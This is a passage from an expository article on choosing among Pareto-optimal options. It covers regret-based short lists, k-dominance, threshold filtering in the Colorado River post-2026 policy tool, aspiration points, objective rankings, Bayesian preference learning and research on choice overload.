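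They tested these on 100,000 artificial options with conflicting objectives. With five objectives and two options per question, their methods suggested the customer's favourite after four and six questions, while the 2012 method took seven. These suggestions were not yet guaranteed to be right, because about 10% of the candidates remained after five questions. With four objectives, the program had to show only about 25 options, three at a time, to identify the favourite with certainty, while a fixed list with the same guarantee had more than 1,000. If the customer accepted a regret of 1%, the difference was much smaller, about 30 options compared with 60.

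The simulated customers in these tests had fixed weights and made no mistakes. A real person could permanently rule out their favourite with one wrong answer. The artificial tests also used at most five objectives. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) notes that most earlier interactive methods don't scale to many objectives, and reports a new one that needs up to several orders of magnitude fewer interactions than the best of them. A later section covers other ways of asking for preferences.

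### Winning on most objectives

An alternative is to relax dominance. One option *k-dominates* another if it is at least as good on some k of the m objectives and better on at least one of them. Here k is a number of objectives, not the length of a list. Setting k = m gives ordinary dominance, and a smaller k removes more options.

Among 1,000 random options with ten unrelated objectives, the average option has about one other that dominates it, about 11 that 9-dominate it, and about 55 that 8-dominate it. Like ordinary dominance, k-dominance uses only the order of the scores, so changing the units or zero points doesn't affect it.

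But k-dominance can go round in a circle. Suppose three flats have these scores on size, quiet and light:

- P: (1, 2, 3)
- Q: (2, 3, 1)
- R: (3, 1, 2)

Q beats P on size and quiet, R beats Q on size and light, and P beats R on quiet and light. Each flat is 2-dominated by another, so none remains, although ordinary dominance would keep all three. The same cycle can occur with ten flats and ten objectives, with each flat beating the next on nine. Even the smallest relaxation of dominance can therefore leave the overseer with no flats to choose from.

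Because k-dominance ignores the size of differences, it can cause high regret even when there is no circle. A flat that scores (6, 6, 1) 2-dominates one that scores (5, 5, 9). If the list dropped the second flat, a tenant who cares only about light, the third score, would lose 89% of the value. When Nanongkai and colleagues tested a list based on k-dominance, its maximum regret was so high that they left it out of their graphs.

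Xie and colleagues also compared the approaches in their survey by asking 104 online participants which of four lists of five basketball players had the best statistics. About 45% chose the regret-based list, 23% a distance-based one and 19% one based on k-dominance. The question was about each list's overall quality, so the answers don't show whether a list included a participant's own favourite player.

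### Preferences that aren't weighted sums

The main objection to regret-based lists is that people may not judge options by a weighted sum. If B is lowered to (5, 5), in the dent described in the first section, a list of only A and C has zero regret under any weighted sum. But a tenant who judges a flat by its worse score would value B at 5 and the others at 2, so the same list would have a regret of 60%.

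*K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Qi, Zuo and colleagues, 2018) studies customers who multiply scores instead of adding them, as economists often assume. A very low score on one objective is then hard to make up for with high scores on others. For example, if a tenant values a flat at the square root of the product of its size and quiet scores, and B is back at (6, 6), the regret from seeing only A and C is 29%, compared with 8% for weighted sums. The survey gives a guarantee for multiplicative rules that improves with list length at about the same rate as CUBE's. It also covers rules in which each extra point is worth less, or more, than the one before.

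Some people want less of something that others want more of, such as floor space. *GRMR* (2020) extends the problem to these preferences by allowing negative weights. Most existing algorithms, including the greedy one, don't work with negative weights because they rely on a higher score never being worse.

No short list can limit regret for every rule under which higher scores are never worse. If a tenant has no use for a flat that scores below 6 on size or quiet, A and C are worth nothing to them, and the regret is 100%. The same can happen whenever the list leaves out an option on the front, because someone may require at least that option's scores.

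## Colorado River policies and filtering by thresholds

A tenant who won't accept a flat that scores below 6 on size or quiet can cross out every flat that fails, without weighting the criteria or comparing flats with each other. Engineers have built the same idea into software for a long-running dispute over the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people in the western United States.

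The river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, can together hold about four years of its flow. The rules for operating them, which expire at the end of 2026, set how much water Powell releases and how much deliveries from Mead shrink as its water level falls. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, had to replace these rules without knowing how much water the river would carry.

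### 463 policies in 500 futures

Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, built a research tool for comparing possible rules for Lake Mead. Each policy is a list of lake levels with a cut in deliveries for each level. An evolutionary algorithm proposed policies, Reclamation's river model scored them, and the search returned 463 non-dominated ones. Less is better on all eight objectives:

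- *Upper basin*: how often the river delivers less than 75 million acre-feet downstream over ten years, how much water Powell releases on average, and how often Powell falls below 3,490 feet. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.
- *Lower basin*: how often Mead falls below 1,000 feet, and the average size, largest size, frequency and longest unbroken run of delivery cuts.

Bonham and colleagues then simulated every policy in 500 futures, which differ in river flow, upstream demand and starting lake levels. Each policy therefore has 500 results for each objective. A *robustness metric* reduces these to one number, and the tool offers eight types, including:

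- *Satisficing*: the share of futures in which the policy meets a threshold that the user sets.
- *Maximin*: the policy's result in the worst future.
- *Regret from best*: how far the policy falls short of the best policy in each future, averaged over all futures.

With eight objectives and eight types of metric, each policy has more than 50 scores, which makes over 23,000 numbers for the whole set.

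### Reading a parallel-coordinate plot

The tool displays the scores on parallel-coordinate plots, as the Amazon display did, with one axis per score and one line per policy. On a similar plot of the flats, with axes for size, quiet and light, B's line passes through 6, 6 and 4, and D's through 5, 4 and 8. B's line is above D's at size and quiet, then crosses below it before light, so readers can quickly see that D beats B only on light.

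Crossings are easy to see only between neighbouring axes. Eight objectives form 28 pairs, but only seven are neighbours at a time. Users can drag the axes into a different order, and four well-chosen orders are enough to place every pair side by side.

Users narrow down the policies directly on the plot:

1. Drag over the acceptable part of an axis, or type in a limit. Policies outside the limit disappear.
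2. Save the filter, so that the same policies also disappear from the plots for the other metrics.
3. Look at where the remaining lines cross the other axes, and set the next limit.

A linked diagram shows the lake levels and delivery cuts in each remaining policy.

Bonham and colleagues demonstrated this with three thresholds from an earlier study. Mead should be below 1,000 feet less than 10% of the time, Powell should be below 3,490 feet less than 5% of the time, and cuts should average less than 600,000 acre-feet a year. For each policy, they calculated the share of the 500 futures in which it met each threshold.

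| Step | Policies left |
|---|---|
| All policies | 463 |
| Keep those that are non-dominated on the three shares and meet each threshold in at least 70% of futures | 14 |
| Remove those that cut deliveries by more than 2.5 million acre-feet in some year of the worst future | 9 |
| Pick some with different trade-offs by hand | 4 |

Nobody knows how likely each future is, so a share of 70% does not mean a 70% chance of success. A collection with more dry futures would probably give lower shares. The order of the steps also matters, because a policy that was slightly worse on all three shares but had much smaller cuts in the worst future would have been eliminated before anyone looked at that future.

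Thresholds have some advantages over the methods in the previous two sections. People can state them in familiar units, and changing the units or the zero point doesn't change which options pass. However, a filter treats a narrow miss like a large one, so it removes an option that barely misses one limit even if that option is far better than the rest on everything else.

### Different metrics keep different policies

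All 14 policies left after the first step did well on the three thresholds. But in the worst future, the largest annual cut was about a million acre-feet bigger under five of them than under the other nine. Someone who looked only at satisficing could have chosen one of these five without knowing about the larger cut.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose two policies lead to these annual cuts, in thousands of acre-feet, in five possible futures:

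| Policy | Cut in futures 1 to 4 | Cut in future 5 | Futures with a cut below 600 | Average cut | Worst cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 500 | 2,000 | 4 of 5 | 800 | 2,000 |
| T | 700 | 700 | 0 of 5 | 700 | 700 |

S does better than T on satisficing, which measures how often a policy misses the threshold but not by how much. T does better on both the average and the worst case. Bonham and colleagues cite a study of water utilities in which the most robust policy on a regret metric was one of the least robust on a satisficing metric.

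They recommend looking at several metrics before deciding which ones matter. Doing so would have revealed the five policies with severe cuts, but it also gives the user many more scores to set thresholds for.

### Why many thresholds leave nothing

Suppose each threshold passes half the policies, and passing one has no effect on the chance of passing another. With m thresholds, an average of 463/2^m policies remain:

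| Thresholds | Average number of policies left |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 |

With ten thresholds, usually no policies will remain, even though no single threshold looks strict. To keep about ten policies on average, each of the ten thresholds would have to pass 68% of the policies. With 50 thresholds, each would have to pass 93%. Alternatively, the user could drop four of the ten thresholds and keep the original limits on the other six, which would leave about seven policies.

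Real thresholds are not independent. If two scores measure nearly the same thing, their thresholds remove mostly the same policies, so more survive than independence would predict. If two objectives conflict, fewer survive. On a front with two objectives, the better half on one is the worse half on the other. If the user asks for the better half on both, only the middle policy can remain, whereas independence would predict 116 out of 463. With flats A, B and C, the same request leaves only B.

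When no policy meets every threshold, the empty screen doesn't show which threshold to loosen. The user can remove thresholds one at a time to see which policies come back, but must then decide which objective to compromise on, a decision the thresholds were supposed to make easier. Thresholds can also steer the search itself, as a later section explains.

### Grouping similar policies on a map

Another way to deal with hundreds of policies is to group them. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, cites studies suggesting that people can compare at most nine alternatives at a time, and perhaps fewer than three. Bonham proposes a *self-organizing map*, a flat grid of cells in which each cell holds similar policies and neighbouring cells resemble each other. A program makes one as follows:

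1. Rescale the objectives so that none dominates because of its units.
2. Give each cell a set of scores, like those of a typical policy, that changes gradually across the grid.
3. Assign every policy to the cell whose scores are closest to its own.
4. Move each cell's scores towards those of its policies, and move the neighbouring cells' scores in the same direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cells settle.

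Step 4 keeps similar cells together, whereas ordinary clustering forms groups without arranging them. On the finished map, a negotiator might see that average cuts and lake levels both increase from left to right.

The same grid can display other information, such as the delivery cuts in each cell's policies or their robustness. Bonham suggests giving each party a copy coloured by its own robustness metric. Each party marks the cells it likes best, and the negotiators look for a compromise by moving from these cells towards each other. If a party changes its metric, the program only has to recolour the map, because it arranged the policies by their objective scores.

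A map of 12 cells would reduce 463 policies to 12 groups averaging about 39 each. But a cell's colour is an average, so a cell that looks robust can contain a policy that isn't. A flat grid also can't keep all similar policies together if the front has many dimensions. Adding cells describes the policies more accurately but tends to distort their arrangement more, so Bonham recommends the smallest map that is accurate enough without too much distortion.

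### What water managers did with the trade-offs

Rebecca Smith tested trade-off plots with professional water supply planners, as described in *Co-production with Water Managers to Evaluate Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm (MOEA)-assisted Optimization* (2017). The method, ParFAIT (Participatory Framework for Assessment and Improvement of Tools), has two workshops. At the first, in February 2015, Colorado water managers helped define the decisions and objectives for a model of a fictional utility called Eldorado. At the second, in June 2016, four managers and five technical staff from six utilities used the results.

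The search found about 1,000 non-dominated plans for each climate scenario. Smith's team picked 20 by hand for each exercise and showed at most five of the seven objectives, to make the plots easier to read. Participants first had a 90-minute introduction, which included practice on shopping lists scored for cost, nutrition and pleasure. They then had about 15 minutes per exercise to pick two plans for further study.

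With two objectives on screen, five participants weighed both equally, two prioritized one, and two worked out how much of one they would give up for the other. One of the last two started from the plan with the least new storage and accepted about 2 million cubic metres more storage to avoid wasting 3.3 million cubic metres of water a year. When Smith added two more objectives for the same 20 plans, four participants replaced both of their choices, three replaced one, and two kept both.

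The fifth objective was the number of years with restrictions on water use. Eldorado's policy allowed five such years in 25, and all nine participants used this objective as their first filter. In a scenario with 4°C of warming, every plan had at least five years of restrictions, and those with exactly five did badly on at least two other objectives. Once they saw this tradeoff, six of the nine participants loosened the limit. Four accepted one or two extra years, and two accepted four extra years.

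Smith reports that choices diverged as participants received more information. The 18 choices in each exercise covered seven different plans with two objectives, five with four, and 10 to 12 with five. But the climate scenario also changed when the fifth objective was added, so that objective may not have caused the increase. Only the comparison between two and four objectives used the same plans, and choices were slightly less varied with four.

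The link between decisions and results confused participants most. They asked why very similar plans performed so differently, why very different ones performed alike, and why some measures never appeared in the plans they liked. One asked, "How many objectives is too many?" To make the links between decisions and results easier to see, Smith later used *regression trees*, which split the plans according to the few decisions that affect the scores most.

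Participants rated the trade-off information 3.7 out of 5 for learning about their own systems and 3.9 for planning. The only two who gave it top marks for planning came from utilities that had already used such a search. Managers with this experience also said that some surprising results turned out to be errors in the model, and that many staff who saw results once a month had to relearn how to read them each time. The workshop shows that professionals can work with 20 selected plans and five objectives, but it didn't test whether they could cope with hundreds of plans or dozens of scores.

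### A public tool for designing river rules

Smith later joined Reclamation, which worked with the University of Colorado and the company Virga Labs to expand the research tool into a public one. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the tool was available from December 2023 to March 2026. Anyone could register and use it in a web browser.

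Unlike the research tool, the web tool let people design their own policies, which the Bureau of Reclamation calls strategies. *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* (Smith and Bonham, 2025) lists seven ways to set releases from Lake Powell and eight ways to set deliveries to the lower basin, or 56 combinations. Each had dozens of settings, such as the lake levels at which cuts begin. Reclamation's river model then simulated the strategy on remote computers. Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* page gives the number of possible futures as over 8,000.

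The tool displayed each strategy's trade-offs, its robustness and the conditions under which it failed. Users could choose from more than 100 performance measures and set their own definitions of robustness. All strategies were anonymous, and users could compare theirs with others. Reclamation had added strategies from an evolutionary search to the tool, partly so that a state or tribe could test an idea without drawing attention to itself.

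Smith and Bonham note that the tool left out other reservoirs, voluntary conservation and how cuts would be shared among users, all of which the new rules had to address.

### From the tool to the published alternatives

US law required the Bureau of Reclamation to compare several alternatives in an environmental impact statement before adopting new rules. In slides from March 2024, the bureau presented the tool as a way to get from hundreds of strategies to "a handful" of alternatives. The draft statement of January 2026 contained five alternatives. In it, the bureau wrote that using the tool did not count as formal input, but that insights from more than 500 strategies entered in the tool had informed the alternatives.

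Two of the five alternatives can be linked to the tool through organizations that contributed to them. Smith and Bonham report that environmental groups, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to develop their input. According to Western Resource Advocates (2026), an environmental group, one alternative grew out of a proposal by environmental groups, and Reclamation developed another with the two federal agencies. This doesn't show that the tool changed what they proposed. Strategies in the tool were anonymous, so outsiders can't trace a particular strategy to an alternative.

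Factors other than thresholds also shaped the list. The law required one alternative in which Reclamation took no action, and another consisted of what it could do without new agreements. In The Water Desk's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, John Berggren of Western Resource Advocates said that Reclamation wanted a range wide enough to include whatever it finally decided. That aim is closer to the coverage rule for short lists than to a search for the best policies.

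The method did affect how Reclamation tested the alternatives. In a comment published by Audubon (2026), conservation groups welcomed the draft's use of a hotter, drier climate instead of an assumption that the river would soon recover.

### What the states did not settle

The seven states were meanwhile negotiating over who would take less water. In May 2026, Arizona, California and Nevada jointly proposed to save at least 3.2 million acre-feet by the end of 2028 (Lower Division States, 2026). By June the seven states were deadlocked, and Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if they didn't agree, as Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*.

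The final statement, published on July 31, had six alternatives. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page, the states never reached a consensus on long-term rules. On August 21, the Department of the Interior, which includes Reclamation, adopted a ten-year framework but detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) credits ideas in the two-year rules to proposals from both basins and from tribes. Some of the proposers may have used the tool, but the federal government made the final choice.

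Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its total water supply (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026). Nevada sued over the federal government's plan for the river, and Arizona joined the lawsuit in October (Myskow, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*, 2026). Arizona's largest supplier of river water then asked to join, while still seeking a deal with California and Nevada through 2028 (Edwards, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*, 2026). In early November, the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026). The courts may therefore have to rule on how the states share the cuts, a question that users of the public tool could not explore.

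## Stating preferences before or during the search

The search in the Colorado study returned 463 policies before anyone applied a threshold. If the overseer states some preferences earlier, a program can concentrate on one part of the front and return far fewer options. The overseer can do this without knowing exact weights, by naming the scores they hope for, limiting the trade-offs they would accept, or ranking the objectives by importance.

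### Naming the scores one hopes for

An *aspiration point* is a list of hoped-for scores, one for each objective. In 1980, Andrzej Wierzbicki published a way to score options against it. His method works like the Chebyshev scalarization with its tie-breaker, but measures shortfalls from the hoped-for scores instead of the ideal point. Let zᵢ be the hoped-for score on objective i and xᵢ the option's actual score. The *achievement function* is

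s(x) = max wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ) + ρ Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ)

The maximum and sum run over all objectives. The weights wᵢ put the objectives on comparable scales, and ρ is a small number such as 0.01. The program searches for the option with the smallest s. *Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for objectives where less is better.

Suppose the tenant hopes for a size of 7, a quiet score of 6 and a light score of 6, and all the weights are 1. The table gives each flat's shortfalls. A negative number means the flat exceeds the tenant's hope for that objective.

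| Flat | Size | Quiet | Light | Largest shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | −3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

B and D tie on the largest shortfall, but D has the smaller sum, so the program returns D. If the tenant finds D too noisy and raises the hoped-for quiet score to 7, D's largest shortfall becomes 3 while B's stays at 2, and the program returns B.

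None of the five flats meets all three of the original hopes, so a threshold filter with the same numbers would have rejected them all. The achievement function always selects an option. If the hopes are too modest, s becomes negative and the program still searches for an option that exceeds them by more.

### Limiting the trade-offs

Some overseers can't name a score but are sure they would never give up a lot of one thing for a little of another. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp base their method for trimming the ends of a front on a definition by Arthur Geoffrion, to which they add a limit L. When more is better, an option x stays if it passes a test against every rival y. For each objective i on which y is better, there must be some objective j on which x is better and

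(yᵢ − xᵢ)/(xⱼ − yⱼ) ≤ L

A rival removes x if it leads x on some objective by more than L times x's largest lead over the rival. Without the limit L, this is ordinary dominance. Lowering L lets each option remove more rivals.

Flat B is 4 points quieter than A and 3 points smaller, a ratio of 1.33. The ratio between B and C is the same. A limit of 2 on this ratio keeps all three flats, while a limit of 1.3 keeps only B.

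The effect is large when there are many objectives. With ten unrelated objectives whose scores are spread evenly over the same range, the chance that one of two random options removes the other is 0.2% under plain dominance, 2% with a limit of 5 and 18% with a limit of 2.

However, this rule can produce cycles, as k-dominance can. Flats P, Q and R from the section on regret have scores of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). R scores 2 points higher than P for size and 1 point lower on each of the other objectives. With a limit of 1.5, R removes P, P removes Q and Q removes R, so the tenant has no flats left to choose from.

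Comparing totals avoids the circle. Now y removes x only if the sum of y's leads is more than L times the sum of x's leads. This is equivalent to y having the higher weighted sum for every set of weights in which no weight is more than L times another. P, Q and R all stay, because their leads over each other add up to the same amount. For the ten unrelated objectives and a limit of 2, one point removes the other in about 40% of comparisons.

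### Ranking the objectives

A ranking asks for less than a set of weights, but it can remove even more options than it might seem. Suppose an option's value is a weighted sum of its scores, with the most important objective first:

w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ ≥ 0

Let dᵢ be the first option's lead over the second on objective i, and let Dₖ = d₁ + … + dₖ be the running total over the k most important objectives. The first option is at least as good as the second for every set of weights that fits the ranking if and only if no Dₖ is negative.

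To prove this, rewrite the difference in value as

(w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + wₘDₘ

Because of the ranking, the factors multiplying the running totals are never negative. So if no running total is negative, the sum isn't negative either. Conversely, if some running total Dₖ is negative, someone who weighs the first k objectives equally and ignores the rest would prefer the second option.

A program can therefore replace each option's scores with running totals and apply the ordinary dominance filter. If the tenant ranks size first, quiet second and light third, the flats have these totals:

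| Flat | Size | Size and quiet | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| E | 1 | 9 | 15 |

A now dominates C, and D dominates E. Before the ranking, all five flats were on the front.

For random options, the leads d₁, d₂ and so on act like the steps of a random walk, and the first option wins if the walk never goes below zero. A theorem by Erik Sparre Andersen gives the probability of this as C(2m, m)/4^m, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Either option can win, so the ranking settles a comparison with probability 2·C(2m, m)/4^m.

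| Objectives | One option dominates the other | One option wins, given the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 25% |

When the objectives are ranked by importance, the chance that one option beats another halves each time the number of objectives roughly quadruples, whereas under plain dominance it halves with each added objective. Among 1,000 options with ten objectives, 176 others beat the average option under the ranking, while about one dominates it.

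These figures depend on several assumptions:

- *A weighted sum.* If the tenant has a strict minimum for quiet, the ranking could remove the only flat they would accept.
- *A common scale.* "Size matters more than quiet" has to mean that a point of size is worth at least as much as a point of quiet. If the tenant switches to square metres, the same ranking makes a different claim.
- *Similar, unrelated leads.* The theorem needs leads that are independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, equally spread out and never exactly tied. If scores vary far more on the top objective than on the others, that objective alone settles nearly every comparison.

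Rankings still help when the objectives conflict. In the earlier example of people dividing a cake, no division dominates another, but with ten people, a ranking settles 20% of comparisons between random divisions that favour nobody. One division's ten leads over the other add up to zero. If they are arranged in a circle in ranked order, exactly one starting place keeps the running total from ever becoming negative, and it is just after the total's lowest point. The top-ranked objective has a 1 in 10 chance of being that place, so each division has a 1 in 10 chance of winning. However, ranking the objectives here means deciding whose slice matters most.

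### Steering a search towards an aspiration point

An evolutionary program can also use preferences while it searches. For example, R-NSGA-II sorts options into layers as NSGA-II does, but replaces crowding distance with closeness to the aspiration point. It also thins out near-duplicates so the population doesn't converge on a single option.

Li and colleagues tested whether using an aspiration point helps by comparing six programs that use one with three that don't, on artificial problems with 2 to 10 objectives. They ran each program 31 times. Some of the aspiration points were on the front, while others were out of reach or too easy to achieve.

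With two objectives, steering often made little difference, because a population that covers the whole curve also covers the part the overseer cares about. As objectives were added, the unsteered programs' options became too sparse to cover any particular region well, and the better of the steered programs outperformed them.

Three of the six steered programs did well overall: R-NSGA-II, PBEA (which uses the achievement function), and a version of MOEA/D that moves its weight vectors towards the aspiration point. Two of the others, g-NSGA-II and RMEAD2, usually did worse than programs with no preferences.

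g-NSGA-II fails because it favours options that meet either all of the aspirations or none. If half the options meet each aspiration, independently of the others, 50% of options qualify with two objectives but only 0.2% with ten. As objectives are added, the rule stops distinguishing between options as quickly as plain dominance does.

Unrealistic aspirations also caused problems. In a test with three objectives, Li and colleagues set an aspiration point better than the best available score on every objective. Two programs spread out over the whole front as if nobody had stated a preference, and three ended up at its edge. Li and colleagues report similar results from preliminary tests with more objectives, and they expect overseers to find it harder to choose a realistic point when there are many.

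They then let a simulated investor revise the aspiration point twice while choosing among shares in 58 companies on the Shenzhen stock exchange. The first problem had three objectives: the average return, how much the return varied, and how lopsided its distribution was. The investor's first aspirations were too high, and the steered programs found much the same portfolios as the unsteered ones. After the investor lowered the aspirations, R-NSGA-II and PBEA found portfolios close to them. Some portfolios were better than the aspiration point on every objective, so the investor adjusted it again.

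A second problem added the risk of extreme returns and the turnover of the shares as objectives. The portfolios from R-NSGA-II and PBEA again moved with the revised aspiration point, but those from the steered version of MOEA/D hardly changed. Li and colleagues' quality measure depends on the aspiration point, so part of the improvement after each revision came from judging the portfolios against a more reasonable point.

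### A hundred objectives

R-NSGA-II also did well in tests with far more objectives, but these tests had little to do with preferences. *Empirical Investigations of Reference Point Based Methods* (Li, Deb and colleagues, 2017) compared it with MOEA/D and NSGA-III on four artificial problems with 25, 50, 75 and 100 objectives. The study gave R-NSGA-II a set of points spread over the front, about 500 for 100 objectives, instead of a single aspiration point, so all three algorithms were used to represent the entire front.

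For 100 objectives, the next table gives the average distance from a sample point on the true front to the nearest option each program found. Smaller distances are better.

| Test problem | R-NSGA-II | MOEA/D | NSGA-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| DTLZ3 | 0.21 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| DTLZ4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

R-NSGA-II had the smallest average distance of the three in every test. MOEA/D's options were sometimes closer to the front but covered only a narrow part of it. Li and colleagues attribute R-NSGA-II's success partly to its use of straight-line distance, whereas NSGA-III measures only an option's distance from a line.

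R-NSGA-II had an advantage in the comparison because its population was twice as large. When the other two programs were allowed to keep two options per direction, both got closer to the front, but R-NSGA-II still had the smallest average distance. Li and colleagues also used the known shapes of the fronts to spread out the aspiration points, which an engineer with a new problem couldn't do.

An older approach, which solves a separate scalarized problem for each direction, beat all three programs on DTLZ2 with 25 objectives. Its average distance was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for R-NSGA-II. With 100 objectives, its options clustered in one region and its average distance rose to 0.96. Li and colleagues say their results may not be conclusive.

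### Learning preferences from comparisons

Many people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to name scores or rank objectives. A program can work out their priorities from the answers. In an early example described in Li, Liao and colleagues' review, Phelps and Köksalan find weights that fit the answers and use them to guide an evolutionary search.

A *Bayesian* model gives every possible set of weights a probability. After each answer, it raises the probability of weights that make the answer likely and lowers the rest. One wrong answer therefore doesn't permanently rule anything out, as it does in the interactive methods for limiting regret.

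Suppose the tenant cares about size and quiet, any weight on size from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, and 10% of answers are mistakes. The table shows how likely each flat is to be the tenant's favourite after each answer.

| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Prefers A to C | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Prefers B to A | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Prefers B to C | 36% | 60% | 4% |

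After the first answer, B looked unlikely. Two more answers made it the leading candidate, and the program never had to discard A or C. In a more realistic model, mistakes are more common when two options are close in value. If V(x) is the value of x, the chance that the person prefers x to y is often taken to be

1/(1 + e^(−β(V(x) − V(y))))

where a larger β means more reliable answers.

The minimum number of questions grows slowly with the number of objectives. An answer to a two-way question can at best halve the set of plausible weights. With ten objectives there are nine weights to learn, because the tenth follows from the rest. Narrowing each of the nine to an eighth of its range takes three halvings per weight, or at least 27 answers in total. If 10% of answers are wrong, each provides only about half as much information, and the minimum rises to about 51. With five objectives, the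 minimum is 12 answers without errors and about 23 with them.

A complete ranking of ten objectives is one of 3.6 million possible orders, so it gives as much information as about 22 answers that each halve the remaining possibilities. A program that only has to find the favourite among 1,000 options, all equally likely at first, needs at least ten such answers, however many objectives there are. Real programs need more because they can seldom find a question that splits the possibilities evenly.

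### How people got on with interactive methods

Simulated overseers don't get tired or confused. In an experiment at the University of Málaga, 164 students looked for the best balance between economic, social and environmental objectives for a country. Each student used one of three methods:

- *Aspiration points.* The student named hoped-for scores, and the program returned four options from the front.
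- *NIMBUS.* The program showed an option from the front, and the student said which objectives should improve and which could get worse.
- *E-NAUTILUS.* The student started from a poor result and repeatedly chose among points that were better on every objective, until they reached the front.

| | Aspiration points | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 44 | 64 |
| Satisfaction with own performance, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
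| Said the result resembled what they had imagined | 13% | 39% | 41% |
| Stopped because of difficulties or no satisfactory result | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Started again from the beginning | 18% | 43% | 9% |

Aspiration points did worst on most measures, although naming a few hoped-for scores seems like the simplest task. Students using them had to say what they wanted before they knew what was possible, and several complained that they couldn't improve one objective without sacrificing another. E-NAUTILUS users took the longest, about 16 minutes on average, but reported the least effort and tiredness. NIMBUS users were the most confident in their final choice but also the most frustrated during the search.

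An earlier trial compared aspiration points with NIMBUS and found no significant differences, but it had only 16 participants. Both experiments used just three objectives, and the students in Málaga had no real stake in the outcome, so the results may not carry over to an overseer who has ten objectives and must defend the decision.

### Whether long lists overwhelm people

One reason to ask about preferences early is to avoid showing people too many options. The best-known evidence that this matters is an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), in which shoppers could taste either 6 or 24 jams. Of those who saw 6, 30% bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

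Later experiments often failed to find such an effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, a larger choice made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically no effect.

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 results with 7,202 participants and reached a different conclusion. They found that large selections do more harm when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or people mainly want to save effort. Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect was significant.

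The two analyses are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because an average effect near zero can combine harm in some situations with benefits in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues themselves found that people with expertise or clear preferences did better with more options. The effect of having more options was about half a standard deviation more favourable for them than for other people.

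Choice overload is more likely when an overseer looks at a large Pareto front. Scheibehenne and colleagues assume that overload can occur only when a large share of the options are non-dominated, and on a front all of them are. Each option also has many scores to compare. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber (2010), in *Less may be more when choosing is difficult*, varied the number of options and the number of attributes separately. More options reduced satisfaction only when the descriptions covered many attributes.

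Scheibehenne and colleagues list the sizes of these effects. When pencils had one listed attribute, people were slightly happier choosing from 30 than from 6. With six attributes, people were 0.81 standard deviations less happy choosing from 30. For music players, the larger selection did not reduce satisfaction with four attributes but reduced it by 0.54 standard deviations with nine. Both experiments were small. Scheibehenne and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had trouble with large selections when they knew they would have to justify their choice, as an overseer often must.

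The large selections in the 2010 analysis had only 34 options on average, and most were ordinary consumer goods, whereas a search program can easily return several hundred designs with ten scores each. The finding that clear preferences help doesn't prove that asking for them early would help, because someone who has to answer before they are ready may still be unsure what they want.

### Early answers and hidden options

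Early questions can also lead the overseer away from options they would have liked. People tend to stay close to the first number they consider, a bias called *anchoring*. A steered search makes this worse because it computes few options far from the first answer. The tenant who began with an aspiration point saw only D and then B, so they couldn't find out whether A's extra space would have changed their mind about what they wanted.

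People can revise their answers, as the simulated investor did successfully. Students in Málaga also learned from all three methods that the economic and environmental objectives conflicted most. But people revise when something disappoints them, so an overseer who finds the first few options acceptable has little reason to look elsewhere, even if a much better one exists.

The program can also adapt poorly when users change their preferences late in the search, as the steered version of MOEA/D did with five objectives. Li and colleagues warn in the 2019 study that steering can leave a population with too little variety and lead it to an unexpected part of the front.

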